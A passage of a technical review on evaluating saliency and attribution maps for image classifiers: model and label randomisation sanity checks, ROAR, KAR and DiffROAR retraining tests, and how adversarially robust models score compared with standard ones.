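An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It can outline the object in a photograph, but it uses neither a classifier nor training data, so the outline explains nothing about how a classifier decides. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular attribution methods produce maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. It proposed two tests to catch such methods, each of which destroys what a classifier has learned and checks whether its attribution maps change.

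### The two tests

The first test randomises the weights of a trained network. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the output layer's weights, computes a new attribution map for the same image and compares it with the original. The experimenter then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. In the layer-by-layer version, only one layer is random at a time, which shows which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

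The second test, label randomisation, compares two networks' maps of the same test images. The networks have the same architecture, but one is trained on the true labels and the other on labels shuffled among the training images. Nothing in an image predicts its shuffled label, so the second network can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained it until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

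Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of them are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks. One version uses the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in the two maps:

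$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{C_1 + \bar a^2 + \bar b^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}.$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means of the two patches, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance of each, $\mathrm{cov}$ is their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The fourth measure, the histogram of gradients, summarises the edges in each 16-by-16-pixel cell of a map and correlates the two maps' summaries. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not the network's derivatives. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, the average of each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero.

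The result can depend on whether the similarity measure keeps the signs of the attributions. Suppose half of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, and half are white, with value 1, and two networks have gradients that are independent random noise. Both Gradient times Input maps are zero on every black pixel. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, the black pixels come last in both maps, so the expected correlation is about 0.86 even though the gradients are unrelated. With the signs kept, the expected correlation is zero.

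### Which methods passed

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks into disconnected pieces |
| Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still marks most of the digit |

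Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. One of their examples is a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map looked the same after they replaced every weight with a random number.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input on Inception v3, the outline of a bird stayed visible through many stages of randomisation, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients after randomising only the last layer. Someone who looks only at absolute values could therefore mistake a map from a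 randomised network for a sensible explanation.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores remained high, like those of Guided Backpropagation, so the two methods would have had the same result if judged by SSIM alone.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the failure with a small random network. The network has one convolutional layer of many random filters, followed by rectifiers and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores. Let $y$ be a patch of the image, $w$ the weights of one filter, and $V$ the weight that connects this filter's response at $y$ to a class score. If $w \cdot y > 0$, the filter is active and contributes $V w$ to the gradient of that score with respect to $y$.

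Because active filters must have a positive product with $y$, their weights point, on average, in the direction of $y$. In the ordinary gradient, $V$ is negative as often as it is positive, so these contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative values of $V$ to zero, and the remaining contributions add up. If all weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution is

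$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,V)\; w\; \mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

This is a rescaled copy of the image patch and is the same for every class. With enough filters, the whole map approximates the input image. This is easy in convolutional networks because their filters are small. Nie and colleagues calculated that roughly a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, produced only noise.

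In a trained network the recovery is partial because filters in the early layers respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out. Nie and colleagues found that in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the map stayed almost the same whether the final fully connected layers were trained or random, and whichever class the map was computed for. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on some of the weights. It shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but not which parts favour a particular class.

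### Objections and repairs

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images can determine which attribution methods fail a randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so if a random network responds to the image at all, a correct attribution map may show the digit. If that map resembles the trained network's map, the attribution method isn't necessarily at fault.

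Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one responds to. One task paired two small ImageNet photographs, each from a different group of five classes, and the correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. An espresso next to a baboon, for example, was labelled "espresso". They fine-tuned a network to about 77 per cent accuracy on this task. Its gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both photographs. Both methods passed on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld suggested that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods.

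This result is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because training the convolutional layers changes which patches get through. But it does not justify relying on the X-ray map, because a doctor who cannot tell a trained network's map from an untrained network's learns nothing from it about the training, even if both maps are in some sense correct.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to randomising layers from the output down. The layers below the random ones keep their trained weights, and if they do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either. A faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. If one activation is five times as large as another, there is at most about a 6 per cent chance that random weights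 will give the larger one a positive contribution and the smaller one a contribution at least as big. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, the new class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

Their other objection was to the similarity measures. If two patches are uncorrelated, the covariance in the SSIM formula is zero and the similarity score is close to its minimum. Low similarity counts as a good result in the randomisation test, so a noisy map does very well, and the gradients of deep rectifier networks behave much like noise. This may help explain a contradiction that Binder and colleagues found on ImageNet. The gradient beat Guided Backpropagation in the randomisation test, but lost clearly when they blurred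 the highest-scoring regions of each image and measured the drop in the model's output. They recommended using the randomisation test only to establish whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One was Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), which averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the weights from the input layer upwards. The averaging raised the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

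Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network,

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map from the random network. By this measure Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the original verdict. In some settings even a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins.

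Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. A test is reliable if its results stay the same under tiny disturbances and change under large ones. Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and beat the original MPRT in 12 of 16 settings, sometimes by as little as 0.001. The attributions from every method they tried, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the weights changed, so all the methods pass if any change counts as a pass.

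### Robust models and the look of the image

Few researchers have run these tests on adversarially trained networks. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports both tests on networks trained with a variant of adversarial training, with cascading randomisation on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The SSIM between the original and new gradient maps fell as the randomisation moved down through the layers. Fully random networks gave maps that looked blank, and a network trained on shuffled labels gave maps that were all zeros.

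The gradient therefore passes the randomisation test on robust networks too, and its clean look comes from the trained weights. A map that only traced the image's edges would not have changed when the weights were randomised. But it is hard to interpret how similar the maps are before and after randomisation, because a robust model's gradient resembles the image.

Untrained networks can produce image-like gradients too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter and a rectifier across the image and sums the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions are active. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the map shows edges whatever the filter's weights are. In deeper networks, SmoothGrad also turns into a noisy edge detector after randomisation (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).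 If a robust model's gradient follows the object's edges, it will correlate with these edge maps more than a standard model's speckled gradient does, even if both gradients depend entirely on the weights.

Similarity to an edge detector's output is also an unreliable sign that a method has failed when the model is robust. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps most similar to this output came from the methods that failed. But in the linear case that Etmann and colleagues analysed, the most robust classifier's gradient is an exact copy of the image, and Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the image from a random network. The two maps look alike even though the gradient completely describes its classifier and the Guided Backpropagation map contains no information about what a classifier has learned.

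SSIM is also biased towards scoring unrelated maps as similar where both are nearly flat. Suppose two patches are uncorrelated and both have a mean of zero. If each has a variance of $10\,C_2$, the SSIM is $1/21$, or about 0.05, but if each has a variance of $0.1\,C_2$, it is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. Robust models tend to have sparser maps with more flat areas, so this bias can make these maps seem less sensitive to the weights than they are. The noise in a standard model's map has the opposite effect.

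Efficient MPRT favours the robust model instead. A sparse map starts with low entropy, which leaves more room for the entropy to rise. If the random network's map has an entropy of 2.0, a robust model's map that starts at 1.0 scores 1.0, and a standard model's map that starts at 1.8 scores 0.11.

### Robust models and random labels

The label test has a more basic problem, because it needs a network that can fit random labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues found in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) that the usual form of adversarial training cannot produce such a network at ordinary perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, training succeeded at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 but failed at 2/255 and above. Larger networks, other optimisers and a weaker attack did not help. The same failure occurred on two other datasets and with an $\ell_2$ budget.

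Dong and colleagues blamed unstable training. The attack depends on the weights, so a small weight update can abruptly change the direction of the next one. A network that never fits its labels may give nearly the same output for every image, and its gradient is then close to zero everywhere. This could explain the all-zero maps in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. If so, those maps are weak evidence, because the maps from any gradient-based method would change greatly when the second network ignores its input.

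Another form of robust training, TRADES, does fit random labels. It trains the network on unaltered images and adds a penalty if an attack changes the predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues reported these accuracies for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, without data augmentation or other regularisation:

| Labels | Training images | Training images under attack | Test images | Test images under attack |
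|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |

They also got ordinary adversarial training to fit random labels by starting with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifting to the loss on attacked ones. The label test is therefore feasible for robust models, but the two networks it compares differ in their robustness on test images as well as in their training labels. The last two columns show that almost half of the correct predictions on test images survived the attack with true labels, compared with fewer than 2 per cent with random labels. The network trained on random labels is robust around the images it memorised and hardly anywhere else, so its gradients on test images may look noisy for that reason alone. Computing the maps on training images, where both networks resist the attack, would largely avoid this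 problem.

### What a pass is worth

A failed test is a good reason to reject a method for any task that depends on what the model has learned, but a pass is much less informative. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified Gradient times Input that removes the outline left by the plain version. This makes the map more sensitive to the weights, but doesn't establish that the remaining pixels are the important ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used cascading randomisation to validate a new method, and took the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

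That inference does not hold. Suppose someone reverses the pixel ranking in every map a method produces, so that the most important pixel ranks lowest. This reverses both the trained network's map and the random network's map, so the rank correlation between them stays the same. The test therefore gives a perfectly faithful ranking the same score as its exact opposite.

The test is even less suitable for comparing a robust model with a standard one. If the two have the same architecture, randomising all the weights in the same way turns them into the same kind of random network. Any difference in their final scores then comes from the appearance of the trained maps, specifically how much each resembles, or differs in entropy from, the maps of untrained networks. Scores partway through a cascade are no easier to compare, because the remaining trained layers differ between the models, and so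 does the amount of similarity that a faithful map should keep. An experimenter has to change the image's pixels to find out whether the high-ranking ones matter to a model.

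## Removing pixels and retraining: results on robust and standard models

A simple way to test an attribution map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall even if the deleted pixels held little useful information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect using a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar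 look of the images.

### The ROAR and KAR procedures

Hooker and colleagues therefore added retraining to the test and called it ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the pixels with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random initial weights, on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
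4. Repeat for $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with five training runs each, and compare the results with those of a random ranking.

A good attribution map should rank the useful pixels highest, so lower accuracy is better when the test removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the model. Keep and retrain (KAR) instead replaces the lowest-ranked pixels and keeps the top-ranked ones, so higher accuracy is better.

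To check ROAR against a known answer, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features that shared a common noise term. Only four of the features carried information about the label. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

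The results differ because a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract the shared noise. Removing these features worsens the original model's predictions, but a retrained model can subtract the noise using the remaining features. In that sense, the original model did depend on the uninformative features, but a map does not score better under ROAR for highlighting them.

### Standard gradients against a random ranking

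Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They trained about 2,700 networks, using both procedures, five fractions of pixels and five runs for each combination. They also included a ranking from an edge detector. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy after removing the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

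| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete images) | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Input gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |

By this test, the input gradient of a standard model was worse than a random ranking at finding useful pixels, by 18 points on Birdsnap. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were also worse than random at this fraction. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradient of each noisy copy of the image before averaging, did much better than random. VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy copies instead, did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. Part of their advantage may come from a bias towards blurry maps that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found in the test.

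The gradient's poor result is due in large part to the signs of its scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so removing the top 90 per cent leaves the most negative pixels in place, and these can have very large gradients. Their Birdsnap results for ordinary SmoothGrad show the effect of this ranking. A network retrained on only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels reached 64.64 per cent accuracy, and one retrained on only the bottom-ranked tenth reached 65.02 per cent. Both were almost as accurate as a network trained on complete images, while a random tenth gave about 38 per cent.

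When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that pixels were ranked by the magnitude of their scores regardless of sign, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace the distortion to features that several classes share. A pixel that supports a rival class more strongly than the predicted one can receive a negative score and so stay in the image, where it can help the retrained network recognise the right class. In one of their examples, removing pixels ranked by absolute Integrated Gradients brought accuracy 6 per cent below that of random removal. Read fairly, the ROAR results suggest that a standard model's gradient ranks pixels slightly better than random if its sign is ignored, and worse than random otherwise.

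KAR separated the methods much less clearly. With a tenth of the ImageNet pixels kept, accuracy was 63.60 per cent for the random ranking, 67.63 for the gradient and 63.25 for SmoothGrad-Squared. SmoothGrad-Squared had the best ROAR result by more than 50 points, but did no better than the random ranking on KAR. A small random sample of pixels is already enough to classify most photographs, so a good map has little room to improve on it.

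### Scores rise with the strength of the attack

All those rankings came from standard models. Kim and colleagues ran ROAR and KAR on CIFAR-10 with rankings from a whole series of adversarially trained networks, using the loss gradient and the product of the loss gradient and the input. They removed the same five fractions of pixels and trained three new networks for each. To summarise a full curve in one number, they defined

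$$\mu_{\mathrm{ROAR}} = \mathrm{AOC}(\text{map}) - \mathrm{AOC}(\text{random}), \qquad \mu_{\mathrm{KAR}} = \mathrm{AUC}(\text{map}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{random}).$$

AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of pixels replaced, and AOC is the area over it. If the retrained networks average 50 per cent accuracy with the map's ranking and 55 per cent with the random one, $\mu_{\mathrm{ROAR}}$ is about 0.05. On either test, a positive score means that the map's ranking did better than the random one.

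This design avoids one of the problems in comparing robust and standard models. The original model affects the score only by ranking the pixels, and a newly trained network classifies the images. As long as the new networks all have the same architecture and training, neither a standard model's fragility when pixels are missing nor a robust model's lower accuracy on complete images helps or hurts its score. The random ranking is also the same for every model, so subtracting its score shifts all the models' scores equally.

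The training attacks used either the $\ell_2$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and maximised either the cross-entropy loss or Carlini and Wagner's objective. The $\ell_2$ budgets went from 0, which is standard training, to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. Kim and colleagues give the $\ell_\infty$ range as 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, but the upper end was probably 0.04, because that would give 20 non-zero budgets for each norm and their other CIFAR-10 experiments went no higher than 0.02. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a budget of 0.04 is about 5/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

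Both scores rose strongly with the budget for both norms and both kinds of map, except that the plain loss gradient of the $\ell_2$-trained networks improved under ROAR but did not show the same rise under KAR. Stronger $\ell_2$ training thus made the plain gradient better for finding pixels whose removal lowers accuracy, but not clearly better for choosing a small set of pixels to classify from.

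KAR discriminates weakly, but that cannot be the whole reason, because $\ell_\infty$ training did much better than $\ell_2$ training on KAR. Under ROAR, $\ell_2$ training had a slight advantage. Kim and colleagues concluded that $\ell_2$-trained networks are better at emphasising important pixels and $\ell_\infty$-trained networks at identifying unimportant ones. They thought this matched how the maps looked, since the $\ell_\infty$ gradients were very sparse but broken up, and the $\ell_2$ gradients were smooth but less sparse.

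Gradient times Input scored higher than the gradient alone, as expected in a test that replaces pixels instead of changing them slightly.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Kim and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on unaltered images had lower-scoring maps. The relationship was nearly monotonic under both tests, again except for the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks under KAR. They suggested two ways to reduce this trade-off between accuracy and map scores: combining adversarial training with more elaborate attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients, and finding better ways to apply $\ell_\infty$ training, given its large advantage under KAR.

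The trade-off also makes it harder to tell why the scores improve. A larger budget makes the network both more robust and less accurate, so the scores might rise because the network has become simpler in some other way. A useful control would be a standard network stopped early in training, when its accuracy matches a robust network's. Bordt and colleagues found that a standard network's gradients lie closer to the image manifold early in training than at the end, so such a network might also produce better rankings without adversarial training.

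The experiment was also small. The classifier had four convolutional layers and reached 73.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training, more than 18 points below the standard model that Tsipras and colleagues used. The classifier's maps might not be typical of those from networks that fit the data well.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran a broader comparison with larger networks. They tested what they called assumption (A), that pixels with larger input gradients matter more to a model's prediction. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the derivative of the predicted class's logit, so pixels did not rank last just because their scores were negative, a problem that distorted ROAR.

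They began by defining the predictive power of a way of selecting pixels. If $A(x)$ is the set of pixels kept in image $x$, and $x^{A(x)}$ is the image with all other pixels set to zero, the predictive power of $A$ for an architecture $M$ is

$$\mathrm{PredPower}_M(A) = \sup_{f \in M} \Pr\big[f(x^{A(x)}) = y\big].$$

This is the best accuracy that any network of that architecture could achieve on the masked images. Since nobody can search through all possible networks, they estimated it by training a new one on the masked training images and testing it on masked test images. DiffROAR compares the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels when the experimenter keeps a fraction $k$ of each image:

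$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\text{bottom } k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score supports assumption (A), and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

The tilted classifier from the discussion of the image manifold shows how a score can become negative. Its gradient, $(1, 10)$, ranks $x_2$ first. Suppose that $x_2$ is pure noise, so that only $x_1$ indicates the class. With $k$ = 50 per cent, one feature remains. A new classifier trained on $x_2$ alone reaches 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, while one trained on $x_1$ alone reaches 100 per cent. The score is $50 - 100 = -50$ points. The robust classifier, which uses $x_1$ alone, has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and scores $100 - 50 = +50$ points. A negative score means that the features with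 the steepest slope are not the ones that best predict the label. It does not mean that the gradient has been miscalculated, since both gradients here are exact and neither classifier makes errors.

DiffROAR subtracts a ROAR result from a KAR result. The accuracy on the top $k$ is a KAR result, and the accuracy on the bottom $k$ is what ROAR measures after removing the rest. The ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues therefore give signed gradients a score of $67.63 - 66.75 = 0.88$ points at $k$ = 10 per cent, close to the zero expected of a random ranking. The same subtraction gives about 52 points for SmoothGrad-Squared. Adding the $\mu_{\mathrm{ROAR}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{KAR}}$ scores of Kim and colleagues gives the average DiffROAR over all the fractions, because keeping a random tenth of the pixels is the same as removing a random nine tenths, so the random terms cancel.

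### DiffROAR on robust and standard models

Shah and colleagues used four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10, which contains 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. They chose ImageNet-10 to avoid the computation needed to train on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers.

| Dataset | Network | $\ell_\infty$ budgets | $\ell_2$ budgets | DiffROAR of the standard model |
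|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | 1/255, 2/255 | 0.1, 0.25 | Positive |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 4/255, 16/255 | 0.5, 1 | About the same as random for most $k$ |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 0.25, 0.5 | Negative for $k$ below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | 2/255, 4/255 | 1 | Negative for $k$ below 40% |

They measured each score at $k$ = 5 per cent and at every multiple of 10 per cent, and averaged it over five runs, which required training about 100 new networks for each model. The small fractions are the most informative, because the top and bottom selections overlap once $k$ exceeds 50 per cent and are identical at 100 per cent, so every curve ends at zero.

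The robust models had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger budgets generally gave larger scores. On SVHN, robust models scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard model at $k$ = 10 per cent. For the SVHN model with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the top 5 per cent of pixels gave an accuracy about 40 points higher than the bottom 5 per cent.

On SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, the largest gains came at the bottom of the ranking. On SVHN, the top-ranked pixels gave an accuracy of about 75 per cent or more for every model, including the standard one, even at the smallest fractions. Accuracy on the bottom-ranked pixels varied far more, from around 30 to around 80 per cent. Fashion-MNIST showed a similar pattern over a narrower range. Robust training thus seems to have improved these maps mainly by keeping useful pixels out of the lowest ranks, and most of this difference would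 not have shown up under KAR alone.

To find out whether the results depended on the choice of ResNets, Shah and colleagues tested three other architectures on CIFAR-10. These are their approximate scores at $k$ = 20 per cent:

| Architecture | Standard model | Robust model ($\ell_\infty$, 6/255) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | −5 points | 15 points |
| Inception v3 | 2 points | 15 points |
| VGG-11 | 1 point | 15 points |

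The gap between the robust and standard models is consistent, but two of the three standard models scored slightly above zero rather than below it. Shah and colleagues wrote that standard ResNets "grossly violate" assumption (A), which is a fair description of an inverted ranking. Across all the architectures, though, it is safer to conclude that a standard model's gradient gives little information about which pixels will be useful to a new network.

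Shah and colleagues also found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when they lowered the learning rate or removed the momentum or weight decay during retraining, and when they filled the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros. When they used the gradient of the loss instead of the logit, the standard ResNets still scored below zero for $k$ under 30 per cent and the robust ones stayed above zero.

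The evidence on signed gradients is less clear. According to the appendix, they fail the test for both kinds of model. But it also reports that robust models still did better than standard ones, and that using signed gradients improved the standard ResNet-18's score for $k$ under 50 per cent. For the fully connected robust networks on Fashion-MNIST, signed gradients have positive scores at every fraction below 100 per cent.

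Retraining affected some of the conclusions. Without it, the ResNets showed the same contrast, but the fully connected networks had positive scores whether they were robust or standard. Shah and colleagues suspected that the masked images were too different from the original networks' training data, especially at small fractions, and relied on the retrained results.

Kim and colleagues tried 20 budgets per norm on one small network, so their results are better evidence that scores rise steadily with the strength of training. Shah and colleagues tried at most two budgets per norm on each dataset in their main comparison, but they covered four datasets and several much larger networks. They also found a wider gap between robust and standard models.

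Shah and colleagues disagreed with Kim and colleagues about the explanation. Kim and colleagues had illustrated their boundary-tilting account with a two-dimensional dataset, in which the robust classifier's boundary lined up with the direction between the class averages. Shah and colleagues objected that this alignment does not hold in more than two dimensions, citing earlier theoretical work by Ilyas and colleagues. Their own explanation, feature leakage, came from BlockMNIST, a dataset whose useful features they knew in advance.

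### Larger and newer models

Searches found no replication of either comparison on larger or newer models, though one may exist. Hooker and colleagues retrained on the full ImageNet dataset, but only with rankings from standard models. Kim and colleagues tested nothing larger than CIFAR-10, and Shah and colleagues nothing larger than a ten-class version of ImageNet. The retraining evidence therefore does not cover robust classifiers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, or vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

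One likely reason is the amount of computation required. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each point on a ROAR or KAR curve requires a complete retraining, which has kept these tests small. Recent comparisons involving adversarial training have used ROAD, which fills in the deleted pixels and needs no retraining. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarially trained models typically scored higher than standard ones on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports that standard traffic-sign classifiers gave consistently less faithful maps than classifiers with modified training, which included both adversarial training and pruning (removing some of a network's weights). Both findings point in the same direction as the retraining results, but they come from a different test.

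Cai and colleagues propose a form of retraining that keeps the top-ranked pixels and adjusts only the original network's final layer. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining, which could make a comparison on full ImageNet practical. But because the hidden layers stay frozen, a robust network might be less affected by missing pixels whichever attribution map is used to choose them, a problem that full retraining avoids. Each model would therefore again need its own random baseline.

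## What a better retraining score shows

A good ROAR or DiffROAR score means a new network learns more about the labels from the pixels a map ranks high than from other pixels. But the original network may have relied on different pixels, and several other features of the retraining tests can also give an unfaithful map a good score.

### A different network

After masking the images, the experimenter trains a new classifier and no longer uses the one that produced the maps. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text classifiers in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They accepted that, because of this retraining, ROAR can evaluate an architecture but not a particular trained network. Shah and colleagues defended retraining by arguing that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar functions, and cited studies of repeated training runs.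 They also called this assumption the major limitation of ROAR and DiffROAR.

The defence doesn't apply to a robust model if the new network is a standard one, and the new network seems to have been standard in both comparisons of robust and standard models. Shah and colleagues describe adversarial training only for the networks whose maps they tested, and Kim and colleagues don't mention any attack during retraining. Robust and standard networks with the same architecture differ in accuracy, resistance to attack and gradients, so they have not learned similar functions.

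If anything, this mismatch should help the standard model, because the new networks resemble it more closely, yet the robust models' maps scored higher. But the tilted classifier showed that two exact gradients can get very different scores, and the same happens when two classifiers rely on different features. An example is a version of the toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that predicts the label 95 per cent of the time and 100 weak ones. Each weak feature is right 60 per cent of the time, but their average is right 99 per cent of the time. The standard classifier averages only the weak features, while the robust classifier uses only the strong one. Both classifiers are linear, so both gradients are exact.

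When one feature is kept, the standard classifier's DiffROAR score is $60 - 95 = -35$ points, because its top feature is a weak one and its bottom feature is the strong one. The robust classifier's score is $95 - 60 = +35$ points. The 70-point gap reflects a real difference between the classifiers, but no difference in how accurately the maps describe them.

Adversarially training the new networks used to test the robust model's maps would make them more like the model being explained. But it would give up the main strength of the existing comparisons, that all the new networks were trained the same way. Robust networks might learn less from the same pixels, so the experimenter would need a separate random baseline for each kind of training.

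### Redundant features

In the same example, ROAR makes both maps look poor even though each correctly marks the features its classifier depends on, because the remaining features can substitute for the deleted ones. If the experimenter deletes the only feature the robust classifier uses, a new classifier reaches 99 per cent accuracy with the weak features. If the experimenter deletes all 100 features the standard classifier uses, a new classifier still reaches 95 per cent with the strong feature.

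Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely on "great" alone, but after the experimenter masks that word, a new classifier can use "liked". Their solution, recursive ROAR, masks the top-ranked tenth of the words, trains a new network, uses that network to rank the remaining words, masks the next tenth, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round will mask it.

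Hooker and colleagues had checked ROAR on artificial data whose four informative features can substitute for one another. On the same data, with the features ranked by the weights of a linear model, recursive ROAR gave the same accuracy curve as removing the features in the ideal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a set of medical records used to predict diabetes, only the recursive version identified the gradient as faithful.

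Recursion makes the problem of testing a different network worse, though, because from the second round onwards the maps no longer come from the original model. To test a robust model this way, an experimenter would have to repeat adversarial training in every round, and the result would describe adversarial training in general more than the original network.

### Smooth maps score better

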